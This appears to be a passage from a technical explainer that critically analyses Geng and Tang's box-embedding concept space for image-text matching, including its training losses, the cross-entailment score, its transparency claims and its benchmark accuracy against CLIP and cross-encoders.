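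The advantage nearly disappears on GQA, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A second version of FALCON did slightly worse there with boxes (55.4%) than with either alternative (55.7% and 55.8%). Birds form a deep taxonomy, which suits nested boxes. The GQA concepts in this test are mostly flat groups, such as "sitting" and "standing", and so are Geng and Tang's concepts. FALCON is therefore good evidence that boxes store hierarchies well, but only weak evidence that they are the best choice for a list of colours, materials and everyday objects.

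### Training the concept space

Geng and Tang train their concept space without looking at a single image. They use only the labels attached to objects in a dataset, such as "yellow, small, rubber, cylinder". For each pair of concepts, the target is a ratio of counts:

$$P(y_1 \mid y_2) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(y_1 \text{ and } y_2)}{\mathrm{count}(y_2)}$$

If 1,000 objects carry the label "yellow" and 500 of those are also "rubber", the target for rubber given yellow is 0.5. Training then moves the boxes until their own entailment probability, Q, is close to the target, P. The loss for one ordered pair is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

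$$P\log\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-Q}$$

It is zero when Q equals P and grows as the two differ more. The program calculates it for the pairs of labels on each object and averages over all objects, so common label combinations influence the boxes more than rare ones.

An object's own labels supply only pairs of concepts that do occur together. If the boxes were trained on these alone, they could all expand and overlap, because nothing would penalise an overlap between "red" and "blue". *Faithiful Embeddings for EL++ Knowledge Bases* (2022), which applies boxes to collections of logical statements, reports heavy overlap of this kind when training leaves out negative examples. Geng and Tang therefore add negative concepts to each object's labels. For CLEVR, the negative pairs come from one family of attributes, such as two colours. For GQA and for COCO's photographs, the program draws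 concepts at random from the whole list. A random draw may produce a pair that does occur together, but this is harmless because the target is still the counted probability.

The loss contains only conditional probabilities, which determine the boxes' relative sizes but not their overall scale. Patel and colleagues got poor results on WordNet when they trained on conditional probabilities alone, so they added a penalty on very large boxes. Geng and Tang's loss has no such penalty, but their published examples still fit well, perhaps because their vocabularies are much smaller.

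The program stores each box as a lower corner and a set of widths that can't be negative, so the upper corner never falls below the lower one. The corner and the widths are each a vector of 50 numbers. For COCO, Geng and Tang kept the 35 most frequent attributes, such as "fluffy" and "parked", and 29 categories, such as "dog" and "pizza". The concept space for these 64 concepts has 64 × 2 × 50 = 6,400 numbers, and two passes through the data are enough to train it. CLIP has hundreds of millions, but a fair comparison would also count the image and sentence networks that Geng and Tang train afterwards.

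A table of the target probabilities would be even smaller than the boxes that reproduce it, with one number for each of the 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of concepts. Someone who only wanted to know how often cars are parked could look up the exact answer in the counts. The boxes are useful because they also provide a place to put a new image or sentence, and because they give probabilities for combinations of three or more concepts, which the pairwise table lacks.

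### Querying the space, and what "entailment" means in it

To query the space, a person names two concepts and the program calculates their entailment probability. Geng and Tang give six examples from the space they trained on GQA:

| Query | Learned by the boxes | Counted in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| White, given snow | 0.910 | 0.974 |
| Parked, given car | 0.228 | 0.244 |
| Cloudy, given sky | 0.173 | 0.192 |
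| Smiling, given person | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Orange, given bus | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Old, given building | 0.032 | 0.048 |

The largest absolute error is for snow, and the largest relative error is for buildings, where the learned value is a third too low. Errors like the one for buildings add little to the loss. By the formula above, the error for snow adds about nine times as much.

"Entailment" is a misleading word for these numbers. In logic, A entails B if B must be true whenever A is. The 0.048 for old buildings only means that about one labelled building in twenty is also labelled "old". Far more of the buildings may be old, since annotators don't write down everything they see, and Geng and Tang describe the labels in COCO and GQA as substantially noisy. Even a value near 1 doesn't establish entailment in the logical sense. If every zebra in a dataset happened to be standing, the box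 for "zebra" would end up inside the box for "standing", just as "dog" ends up inside "animal" in a WordNet model. The boxes wouldn't show that the first is a coincidence and the second is true by definition.

*Learning Visual-Semantic Subspace Representations* (Moreira, Marques and colleagues, 2025) uses a representation that is closer to logic than boxes are. It assigns each statement a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. One statement implies another if its subspace lies inside the other's. "Not red" also has its own subspace, whereas it can't have its own box. But the proof requires that the data contain no more distinct combinations of labels than there are labels. Even the simple world of CLEVR doesn't meet this condition, because it has 15 labels and 96 combinations of colour, shape, material and size.

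Because the boxes reproduce counts, they also reproduce any bias in the counts. Geng and Tang discuss the word "monarch", which language models tend to associate with "male" more than with "female". They propose setting the two target probabilities equal by hand and training the boxes on the corrected targets. A person can find the biased number and change it, which is a real advantage over CLIP, where this is hard to do. However, Geng and Tang don't test the correction, and "monarch" isn't in any of their image vocabularies. Changing one pair may also not be enough, because other concepts associated with "male" in the data would keep their old targets, and the projection models, which map images and sentences to boxes, would still learn from the original examples.

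### More axes and more concepts

Geng and Tang chose 50 dimensions by experiment. They trained concept spaces with 24, 50 and 96 dimensions, trained an image projection model for each, and measured how well it recognised concepts. They used accuracy for categories such as "dog" (or attributes, for CLEVR) and mean average precision (mAP) for attributes such as "fluffy". mAP is high when images that have an attribute rank above those that don't.

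| Dimensions | CLEVR accuracy | COCO accuracy | COCO mAP | GQA accuracy | GQA mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.572 | 0.848 | 0.213 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0.590 | 0.844 | 0.352 |
| 96 | 0.929 | 0.561 | 0.560 | 0.615 | 0.323 |

At 96 dimensions, accuracy on COCO categories falls from 0.957 to 0.561. The problem must lie in what training finds, because a 96-dimensional space can copy any 50-dimensional arrangement exactly, by giving every box the same range on the 46 extra axes. Geng and Tang suggest that the more complex geometry is harder to learn or leads to overfitting. In *Capacity and Bias of Learned Geometric Embeddings for Directed Graphs*, Boratko, Zhang and colleagues proved that boxes can represent any network of one-way relations without loops, given enough dimensions. They also note that the benefits of such geometries tend to shrink as dimensions are added.

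Part of the reason may be that an entailment probability is a product of one ratio per axis, so small misplacements compound as axes are added. If A covers 94% of B's side on every axis, P(A | B) is about 0.045 in 50 dimensions (0.94⁵⁰) and about 0.003 in 96. To reach the 0.910 for white given snow in 50 dimensions, the ratios have to average about 0.998. Geng and Tang also kept all training settings the same across the three sizes, so tuning them separately for 96 dimensions might recover some of the loss.

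There is less evidence for larger vocabularies. Geng and Tang fitted a concept space to 10,765 nouns from WordNet, which they call the full set, although the WordNet noun hierarchy that Patel and colleagues used has 82,114 entries. The fit had a KL divergence of 0.1308, compared with 0.1172 for the GQA space. This is a harder test than the small vocabularies, because a 50-dimensional space has to reproduce some 116 million ordered pairs using about 1.1 million numbers. The similar divergence is encouraging, but hard to interpret. A single pair with a true probability of 0.5 and a learned one of 0.26 has a divergence of about 0.13, and the overall figure doesn't show whether the errors are small and widespread or concentrated in particular concepts. Geng and Tang didn't use the WordNet space to recognise or match images.

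### Named boxes, unnamed axes

In the square with "rubber" on the left and "yellow" in a strip, each axis had a meaning because the example assigned it one, but training doesn't assign meanings to axes. The loss depends only on the sizes of boxes and overlaps, which stay the same if all the boxes shift together along an axis, an axis is reversed, or two axes are swapped. The axes of a box space are less arbitrary than those of CLIP's joint embedding, where any rotation preserves the scores, because most rotations would tilt the boxes so that their sides no longer line up with the axes. But a person still can't interpret the fact that a concept's box runs from 0.2 to 0.7 on axis 17.

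Even the position of one box relative to another is partly accidental. Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, point out that a small box can move around inside a larger one without changing any probability relating the two, even with softplus. They replaced the fixed corners with random ones drawn from Gumbel distributions, which suit maxima and minima. Every corner then affects the expected overlap, which makes training easier. Geng and Tang use the older softplus boxes, so their training still doesn't determine where a small box sits inside a larger one.

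An axis could still turn out to have a recognisable role. Keeping "red" and "blue" apart requires either a clear gap on at least one axis or small shortfalls on many. If one axis accounted for most of the separation, a researcher could find it by comparing the two boxes. Geng and Tang don't look for such axes, and a second training run could give the same role to a different axis.

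## The cross-entailment score, step by step

Once the concept boxes are in place, Geng and Tang train the two projection models, which give pictures and sentences boxes of their own.

### From an input to a box

The inputs are simpler than an ordinary photograph and its caption. Geng and Tang crop each picture to a single object and generate the sentence from that object's labels. The sentence begins with "There is a", lists the object's attributes in random order, and ends with the kind of object or, in CLEVR, its shape.

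The image network is a Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes information between them. The text network, BERT, does the same with words and parts of words. Each network adds one extra position to its input, and the output at that position is a vector of 768 numbers summarising the whole picture or sentence. The program cuts this vector into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and computes the box from them:

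$$m = W_1h_1 + b_1,\qquad \delta = \max(0,\ W_2h_2 + b_2),\qquad M = m + \delta$$

As with the concept boxes, m is the lower corner, δ holds the widths and M is the upper corner. These final steps have only 38,500 adjustable numbers, so "rubber" is recognised almost entirely inside the Vision Transformer, where a person can't follow the process. Other networks can replace the Vision Transformer as long as the final output is a box. Geng and Tang also built a version on ResNet-50, an older image network.

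### Training each network alone

P(y | x) is the share of input x's box that lies inside the box for concept y. For a small yellow rubber cylinder, it should be close to 1 for those four concepts and close to 0 for CLEVR's other 11. With hard-edged boxes, if every two of the four concept boxes overlap, then all four share a region.

The networks learn this from two losses. The first covers attributes such as "yellow" and averages the following cost over all of them:

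$$\ell_{attr}(y) = \begin{cases} -w\,\log P(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ applies} \\ -\log\big(1 - P(y \mid x)\big) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

With w = 1, the penalty for an attribute that applies is 0.11 if its box covers 90% of the input's box and 2.30 if it covers 10%. For an attribute that doesn't apply, these penalties are reversed. The weight w changes how much a missed attribute counts relative to a false one. The second line of the printed formula has no minus sign. This must be a misprint, because without the minus sign, training would reward the network for placing a yellow object inside the box for "red".

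The second loss covers categories such as "dog", of which each object has exactly one:

$$\ell_{cat} = -\log \frac{e^{P(c \mid x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{P(c' \mid x)}}$$

Here c is the correct category and the sum runs over all categories. The formula usually takes scores of any size, but these shares lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far the loss can fall. If all 29 COCO categories have the same share, the loss is 3.37. If the box lies wholly inside "dog" and outside the rest, the loss is still 2.42. Even so, the loss always falls when the correct share rises or a wrong one shrinks.

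Geng and Tang add the two losses and average over the training objects. They train the image network for ten passes through COCO or GQA and one through CLEVR. The text network needs only one pass and recognises at least 99% of concepts correctly. Its task is easier because each sentence names the concepts it has to recognise.

Both losses measure only how much of the input's box lies inside each concept. A tiny box anywhere in the region where "small", "yellow", "rubber" and "cylinder" overlap scores as well as a large one. The image and text networks can therefore both fully minimize their losses and still produce boxes that differ in size and position.

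### Averaging two shares

The cross-entailment score compares the two boxes in both directions and takes the average:

$$S(\text{image}, \text{text}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{image} \mid \text{text}) + P(\text{text} \mid \text{image})\big]$$

The first term is the share of the sentence's box that lies inside the image's box, and the second is the share of the image's box that lies inside the sentence's box.

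Suppose the cylinder's image has a box of volume 4, and the vaguer sentence "There is a rubber cylinder" has a box of volume 16. If the sentence's box contains all of the image's box, P(text | image) is 1. The image's box fills a quarter of the sentence's box, so P(image | text) is 0.25. The score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. If the two boxes overlapped by a volume of only 0.4, the probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.025, and the score would drop to 0.0625.

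Swapping the two boxes does not change the score. The score is at least 0.5 when one box contains the other, because one of its terms is then 1. With plain volumes, it reaches 1 only if the boxes coincide.

Because the score is symmetric, it doesn't distinguish between two cases that matter for matching. When the sentence's box contains the image's, the sentence is true but vague. When the image's box contains the sentence's, the sentence adds details the network didn't find in the picture. For example, it might describe the object as rubber when the picture is too blurred to show the material. With volumes of 4 and 16, both cases score 0.625. Users can distinguish the cases by looking at the two terms in the average, so a program meant for inspection should display both terms alongside it.

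It is uncertain whether the text network gives vague sentences larger boxes. CLEVR sentences always list all four attributes, so the network is never trained on vaguer ones.

To give a yes/no answer, the program also needs a cut-off, and Geng and Tang state none for matching. For attributes in COCO and GQA, they use the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the training data. F1 falls with both missed and false detections. They may have set a matching threshold similarly. A cut-off of 0.5, the minimum score that containment guarantees, could easily reject correct pairs in 50 dimensions.

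### Small misplacements in 50 dimensions

Small misplacements also compound across the axes in the match score. If two boxes of equal size overlap along 95% of their width on each of the 50 axes, the score with plain volumes is 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077. At 99% overlap, it is 0.605. The overlap must be about 98.6% on every axis for the score to reach 0.5.

Differences in size have a similar effect. If the sentence's box contains the image's box and is 10% wider on every axis, it has 117 times the volume, and the score is 0.504. If it is only 1% wider, the score is 0.80. With plain volumes, most scores should be close to 0 when neither box contains the other and close to 0.5 when one does. Scores near 1 require boxes that almost coincide.

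The softened volume that Geng and Tang use makes the decline less steep. For boxes one unit wide, an overlap of 95% on every axis gives a score of 0.25 instead of 0.077. But softening also raises the scores of wrong pairs. If a sentence has "large" where it should have "small", its box might line up exactly with the image's on 49 axes, with a gap of one unit between them on the last. This pair would score zero with plain volumes but 0.24 with softened ones, almost the same as the correct pair with 95% overlap on every axis.

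A trained space may separate "small" from "large" by a wider gap or on several axes, which would lower the wrong pair's score. The comparison still shows that the two boxes in a correct pair must line up closely with each other as well as sit inside the right concepts.

### A coefficient from plant ecology

The averaging rule is much older than box embeddings. Let a be the volume that two boxes share, and let b and c be the volumes that belong to only one of them. The cross-entailment score with plain volumes is then

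$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+c}\right)$$

This is the second Kulczyński coefficient. *pairwise_kulczynsk_2* (2023), the documentation of a function for the statistical language R, gives the formula, where a, b and c count the cases in which two yes/no properties occur together or alone. Ball, in *Kulczynski Index*, cites a 1927 paper by Kulczyński on plant communities in the Pieniny mountains. The coefficient also has a version for quantities such as volumes, which Quantargo's *Weighted Kulczynski distance* defines by dividing the shared amount by each total and averaging the results.

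Ecologists have several other ways to measure how often two species share a location, and these also work for boxes. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables and properties that do not depend*, shows that Dice's coefficient is the harmonic mean of the two conditional probabilities, Ochiai's is their geometric mean, and Simpson's is the larger of the two. The Jaccard coefficient is better known in computer vision as intersection over union. *Constructing Social Networks From Binary Data* (2018) describes it as the probability that both properties hold, given that at least one does.

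| Two boxes | Cross-entailment | Intersection over union | Dice | Ochiai | Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume 4 inside volume 16 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Volumes 4 and 16, overlap 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Volumes 4 and 4, overlap 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Volume 0.01 inside volume 16 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.025 | 1 |

An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric or harmonic one, so only Simpson's coefficient is more lenient than cross-entailment. The last two rows show where this leniency could cause trouble. Two equal boxes that half overlap score about the same as a tiny box inside a huge one, although the two cases' intersection-over-union scores differ by a factor of more than 500. If an unclear picture made the image network output a very large box, every sentence whose box fitted inside would score at least 0.5,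 including sentences that contradict each other. Intersection over union, however, would give a vague but true sentence a very low score.

Warrens also discusses whether a coefficient should be zero when two properties are statistically independent. Cross-entailment is not zero in that case, because P(A | B) equals P(A) when boxes A and B are independent. Two such boxes that each fill 60% of the space would score 0.6. This should rarely matter for Geng and Tang, because an input's box has to fit inside several concepts at once and can't fill much of the space.

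### Where the named concepts drop out

Geng and Tang say that their system has "a more transparent inference process" than conventional matchers such as CLIP. On their project page, they add that direct queries to the concept space allow "targeted debugging". But the formula for the match score contains no concepts. Concepts affect the score only through training, by determining where the two networks learn to place their boxes, so deleting every concept box after training wouldn't change the match scores.

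Geng and Tang's other application, answering questions about CLEVR scenes, works differently. To answer "Are there more cubes than yellow things?", the program assigns each object the shape and colour with the highest entailment probabilities, then counts. Because the calculation uses the named concepts, a person can trace a wrong count back to a wrong colour.

An image and a sentence can share a concept and still get a low match score. Suppose, in one dimension, that the box for "yellow" runs from 0 to 10, the image's box from 1 to 2, and the sentence's box from 8 to 9. Both inputs' boxes lie wholly inside "yellow", so both inputs have the concept with probability 1. But their boxes don't overlap, so the cross-entailment score is 0 with plain volumes and about 0.002 with softened ones. If "yellow" were the only concept, a person comparing the inputs concept by concept would expect a perfect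 match.

The reverse can't happen with plain volumes, because a high score forces the concept probabilities to agree. Let q be the smaller of the two entailment probabilities. The region that the boxes share makes up at least a fraction q of each box, so for any concept y the two probabilities can differ by at most 1 − q. Neither entailment probability can exceed 1, so q is at least 2S − 1. Therefore

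$$\big|P(y \mid \text{image}) - P(y \mid \text{text})\big| \;\le\; 1 - q \;\le\; 2(1 - S)$$

A score of 0.95 guarantees that the image and the sentence differ by no more than 0.10 on any concept. At 0.625 the limit is 0.75, and at 0.5 or below there is no limit. The claim of transparency is therefore better supported for strong matches than for rejections. If the program accepts a pair with a score near 1, the person can rely on the two inputs having nearly the same concept probabilities, but a rejected pair may not differ on any named concept.

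### Pulling matching boxes together

Joint training reduces the risk of such misplacements. In this extra stage, Geng and Tang train the two networks together on matching pairs, adding a third loss to the two networks' own:

$$L_{joint} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[P(\text{image}_i \mid \text{text}_i) + P(\text{text}_i \mid \text{image}_i)\big]$$

This loss is the negative of the average cross-entailment score over N true pairs, so a lower loss means more overlap. The printed formula omits the minus sign here too, and minimizing it as written would push matching boxes apart. In the one-dimensional example, joint training could move both boxes to the interval from 4 to 5, which would raise the score to 1 without changing either input's probability of being yellow.

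This loss contains only true pairs, whereas CLIP's contrasts true pairs with false ones. By itself, it would reach its minimum if every picture and sentence had the same box. The networks' own losses prevent this, because they still require a yellow object's box to lie inside "yellow" and outside "red". If Geng and Tang also let the concept boxes move during joint training, they add the concept space's original loss so that the boxes still reproduce the counted probabilities.

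When two boxes are far apart, a small movement hardly changes their overlap, so this loss gives only a weak training signal. In the one-dimensional example, moving the boxes closer by a hundredth of a unit raises the softened score by only about 0.00002, and gaps on several axes would make the effect smaller still. For their matching experiments, Geng and Tang ran joint training for one pass through the data, and the scores of true pairs levelled off within a few hundred steps. This fast convergence suggests that separately trained boxes often overlap before joint training begins.

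On the project page, Geng and Tang show that networks trained separately on images and on text in several languages produce consistent patterns of concept probabilities. This supports the idea of a shared concept space but doesn't establish that the boxes overlap, since the image and sentence in the one-dimensional example also have identical concept probabilities.

### Finding the cause of a low score

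A person can investigate a rejected pair by asking for every concept's probability given the image, and again given the sentence. Suppose the program gives a low score to the cylinder's picture and its correct sentence, and the queries return these invented values:

| Concept | Given the picture | Given the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Yellow | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cylinder | 0.96 | 0.99 |
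| Rubber | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Metal | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The two inputs agree on everything except the material. A look at the picture would confirm that the object is rubber, so the image network made the mistake. CLIP's roughly 768 coordinates are unnamed, so a reader couldn't use them to trace a mismatch to a particular concept in this way. The values for rival concepts needn't add up to 1, because the program calculates each from a separate box. When Geng and Tang display probabilities within one family of attributes, such as colours, they rescale them to add up to 1.

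Correcting the mistake is harder than finding it. In a system with one coordinate per concept, a user can overwrite the value for "metal" and recalculate the score. In this system, the program doesn't compute the score from that value, and many boxes would give the picture a lower probability of being metal. One possible repair is to cut the image's box down to the part inside the "rubber" box, but this works only if the two overlap, and Geng and Tang don't test it.

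If all the concept probabilities agree but the score is still low, the next thing to check is the two entailment probabilities. If one is near 1 and the other near 0, the boxes are very different sizes. If both are low, the boxes probably lie in different parts of the region where their shared concepts overlap, and more joint training might help. These findings describe only the geometry of the space, not the picture.

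### Rules that run in one direction

The simplest alternative is to use P(text | image) alone, which measures how much of the image's box lies inside the sentence's box. The vague but true sentence from the earlier example would score 1 instead of 0.625. A sentence that claimed more than the picture showed would score 0.25. This score fits the question "Does the sentence describe the image?" better than an average does.

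A one-way rule is less suitable for ranking sentences because a vague true sentence, such as "There is a cylinder", scores the same as a full description. Cross-entailment gives the higher score to the sentence whose box is closer in size to the image's, so it favours the more detailed sentence until it becomes more specific than the image.

Order embeddings, which Ivan Vendrov and colleagues introduced in 2016, build the direction into the space. They represent the image and the caption as points with non-negative coordinates, and treat the caption as the more general of the two. The caption's cone contains every point that is at least as large on every coordinate, and the image should lie inside it. For an image at x and a caption at y, the penalty is

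$$E(x,y) = \|\max(0,\ y - x)\|^2$$

With the caption at (1, 2) and the image at (3, 2.5), the penalty is 0. Swapping the two points raises the penalty to 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. A caption at the origin would have no penalty with any image, which is the extreme case of the vagueness problem.

Hyperbolic models use cones in a curved space where the volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This leaves room for hierarchies that branch at every level. Pal, van Spengler and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, describe two such models: MERU, which Desai and colleagues introduced in 2023, and their own HyCoCLIP. Both place general inputs near the centre and specific ones further out. Each point q has a cone that opens outwards, with half-angle

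$$\omega(q) = \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\|\tilde q\|}\right)$$

where κ sets the curvature, K is a constant of 0.1, and the norm in the denominator is the length of the point's spatial coordinates. For κ = 1, a point with length 0.4 has a half-angle of 30 degrees, and one with length 2 has a half-angle of about 6. General inputs thus get wide cones that can hold many specific ones.

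The program checks whether an image lies in a caption's cone by measuring the angle at the caption's point between the direction straight away from the centre and the direction to the image. The training loss is zero if this angle is smaller than the cone's half-angle, and otherwise grows with the difference between them. HyCoCLIP multiplies the half-angle by an adjustable factor. It also applies the rule between images and between texts, treating a crop showing one object as more general than the whole picture and a noun phrase as more general than the whole caption.

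The cones shape the space during training, but the similarity between an image and a sentence is the negative distance between their points, which is symmetric, like cross-entailment. Neither model starts from a fixed list of named concepts, but a user can encode a word such as "yellow" and check which images fall inside its cone.

Training on crops and phrases improved HyCoCLIP's classification. Pal and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP, MERU and HyCoCLIP on the same 20.5 million image-text pairs. CLIP reached 36.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, MERU 35.4% and HyCoCLIP 41.7%. When CLIP and MERU also received the crops and phrases, their accuracy fell slightly, to 36.2% and 35.0%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain HyCoCLIP's gain. The cones may not explain all of it either, because HyCoCLIP also contrasts crops with whole captions and phrases with whole images, which can improve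 matching without cones.

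## What the Cornell experiments show about accuracy

Geng and Tang tested their system on much simpler material than the photographs and captions in the standard COCO retrieval test. They cut each object out of its scene along its outline, which removed most of the background. COCO and GQA include these outlines. For CLEVR, they trained an object detector on a small number of annotated scenes to produce them.

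After dropping rare labels, Geng and Tang kept 64 concepts each for COCO and GQA, while CLEVR needs only 15. The template sentences built from these labels never contain a second object, a position or an unusual word. The main matching tests are yes/no decisions, so the scores aren't comparable with R@1.

### One backbone, two endings

The cleanest test of how the concept space affects accuracy compares two versions of the image network that differ only in their last part. In one, the Vision Transformer's output becomes a box, from which the program reads each concept's entailment probability. In the other, an ordinary classifier head (three layers of artificial neurons) turns the same output directly into concept predictions. Geng and Tang repeated the comparison with ResNet-50, an older image network. In the table, accuracy is measured on categories such as "dog" (or on attributes for CLEVR),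 and F1 is measured on attributes such as "fluffy".

| Image network | Last part | CLEVR accuracy | COCO accuracy | COCO F1 | GQA accuracy | GQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Classifier head | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.663 | 0.841 | 0.567 |
| Vision Transformer | Concept space | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.658 | 0.839 | 0.574 |
| ResNet-50 | Classifier head | 0.997 | 0.897 | 0.625 | 0.733 | 0.401 |
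| ResNet-50 | Concept space | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.621 | 0.724 | 0.429 |

In the 2024 version of the paper, no pair of scores differs by more than 0.007 with the Vision Transformer. With ResNet-50, the concept space loses at most 0.009, and it gains 0.028 on GQA's attributes. In the 2026 journal version, the differences stay within 0.02.

A few of the small losses are probably real. Geng and Tang ran each experiment five times, and the ResNet-50 loss on CLEVR is larger than the variation between runs. The loss also looks larger as an error rate, which rises from 0.3% to 1.0%. Overall, though, boxes work about as well as an ordinary classifier for recognising a fixed list of concepts in a picture.

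The concept space also helped the image network learn faster: accuracy rose more quickly over the first few hundred training steps than with the classifier head. Learning was slower when Geng and Tang replaced the trained concept space with an untrained one that had to learn alongside the image network, so training the boxes beforehand does seem to help. But the curves show accuracy on training images, and the final results in the table were not consistently better.

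This control tests recognition, but matching also requires the image's box and the sentence's box to overlap. The equivalent control for matching would be to train the same Vision Transformer and BERT on the same pairs to output plain vectors, compared by cosine. Geng and Tang instead compared their system with existing matchers, which differ from it in many other ways.

### Matching against CLIP and three cross-encoders

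Geng and Tang compared their system with four other matchers, CLIP, ViLT (2021), BLIP (2022) and FLAVA (2022). ViLT is a cross-encoder, and BLIP and FLAVA contain a part that reads the image and sentence together. Geng and Tang trained these three directly on the yes/no task with swapped sentences. They did not train CLIP or their own system on that task. Instead, they gave CLIP further training on the three datasets with its usual contrastive loss, and gave their own system one pass of joint training.

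| System | Trained on the yes/no task | CLEVR, sentence swapped | COCO, sentence swapped | GQA, sentence swapped | COCO, attributes swapped | GQA, attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Yes | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.536 | 0.576 |
| FLAVA | Yes | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.505 | 0.536 |
| ViLT | Yes | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.515 | 0.555 |
| CLIP | No | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.532 |
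| Concept boxes | No | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.924 | 0.552 | 0.536 |

(The concept system's 0.924 on GQA is the journal version's figure. The 2024 version gave 0.929.)

Error rates are easier to compare when accuracies are this close to 1. On GQA with swapped sentences, the concept system gets 7.6% of pairs wrong, compared with 5.5% for CLIP and 2.0% for FLAVA.

Geng and Tang wrote that their system is more transparent "without sacrificing its performance". That is true on CLEVR, where the system's 0.5% error rate falls between CLIP's 0.3% and ViLT's 0.6%. It is roughly true on COCO compared with CLIP (3.0% against 2.6%), but BLIP and FLAVA make only about a quarter as many mistakes, at 0.8%. It isn't true on GQA, where the concept system has the highest error rate of the five, nearly 40% higher than CLIP's and almost four times FLAVA's. The abstract of the journal version claims only "competitive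 results", which fits these numbers better.

The concept space may not account for the whole gap. BLIP, FLAVA and ViLT were trained on the exact task in the test, and they process the image and sentence together, which usually helps accuracy. CLIP is the closest counterpart, because it also encodes the two inputs separately and wasn't trained on the yes/no task. But CLIP had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, whereas the concept system's image network started from a Vision Transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. That difference could account for some of the 2.1-point gap on GQA, but the experiments lack the control needed to tell how much.

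### How little a swapped sentence tests

On COCO, a program can reject most swapped sentences without using attributes, because a randomly drawn sentence usually names the wrong kind of object. If the 29 categories were equally common, a random sentence would name the right category one time in 29. A program that recognised categories perfectly and ignored everything else would wrongly accept those sentences and make no other mistakes. Since only half the pairs have swapped sentences, its error rate would be 1.7% and its accuracy 0.983.

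In practice, people appear much more often than the other categories. *COCO Attributes* (Patterson and Hays, 2016), the source of the attribute labels, exhaustively labelled about 20,000 objects, including about 5,000 people and about 500 objects from each other category. With that mix, the category-only program would score about 0.96, so the concept system's 0.970 is weak evidence that it uses attributes when it matches COCO pictures with sentences. CLEVR is a better test of this because its sentences contain only attributes (counting shape as one).

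### Swapped attributes

When only some attributes change, recognising the kind of object no longer helps because it stays the same. On COCO and GQA, all five systems score between 0.505 and 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. The concept system ranks in the middle on COCO and near the bottom on GQA. Since all five do little better than guessing, these small differences are weak evidence about the value of a concept space.

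CLEVR appears to be an exception, with every system scoring at least 0.994, but its scores for swapped attributes may be unreliable. Geng and Tang list the same CLEVR scores for swapped attributes as for swapped sentences, to three decimal places, for all five systems. Two tests with different wrong sentences would be unlikely to agree so closely.

Geng and Tang blame noisy labels for part of the poor performance on photographs. COCO's attribute labels are noisy because asking crowd workers about all 196 attributes for every object would have cost too much. For most objects, Patterson and Hays asked only about the attributes most likely to apply, about 20 on average. In a simulation on exhaustively labelled objects, this method recovered about 80% of the true attributes. When Patterson and Hays trained classifiers, they treated the attributes nobody had asked about as absent.

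A dog might be soft without having the label "soft". If the test replaces "furry" with "soft" in a sentence about that dog, the sentence meant to be wrong is actually true, and a program that accepts it loses a point.

A rough calculation suggests that such cases are too rare to explain the COCO scores. The exhaustively labelled objects had 9.35 true attributes on average, so at 80% recall about 1.9 would be missing. Geng and Tang kept only the 35 most frequent attributes. Even if all the true attributes were among those 35, a replacement drawn at random from the unlisted ones would be true only about 7% of the time, and a perfect program would still score above 0.96.

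GQA's labels, which come from a large collection of annotated photographs called Visual Genome, are worse. *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (Pham, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) describes Visual Genome's attribute labels as sparse and noisy, with an average of only 0.73 per object. It also points out that Visual Genome has no negative labels, so if a table isn't labeled "wooden", it may not be wooden or nobody may have mentioned it. Some of these annotations were cleaned up for GQA.

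Pham and colleagues built a denser dataset from GQA and a related collection, which gives a rough idea of how many labels are missing. They asked people to check attributes that were plausible for a kind of object but had too few labels. Of the roughly 612,000 labels this added, 26% were positive. If the same share applied to GQA's test, up to a quarter of the swapped sentences could be true whenever the replacement attribute was plausible, and a perfect program would score about 0.87. That is a serious flaw in a test, but the five systems scored much lower, between 0.532 and 0.576. Missing labels can't be the main reason for those low scores unless the existing labels are also very unreliable.

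Weak recognition of attributes is a better explanation. The concept system's F1 score for attributes is 0.658 on COCO and 0.574 on GQA. An F1 of 0.658 could mean that the network finds about 66% of the labelled attributes and that 66% of the attributes it reports are correct. If a true sentence lists five attributes, the image network would then miss one or two, and the image's box would fail to fit the sentence in one or two respects. Swapping one attribute creates a mismatch of about the same size, so the matching score can't reliably separate a true sentence from an altered one.

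Noisy labels also do harm during training, because the loss for attributes treats every unlisted attribute as false. It therefore penalises the image network for recognising softness in a soft dog that lacks the label. Pham and colleagues call this assumption unsuitable for attributes, since most attributes don't exclude one another. Patterson and Hays also had trouble with attribute recognition. Their best network reached a mean average precision of 0.35 across attributes, compared with 0.08 for chance.

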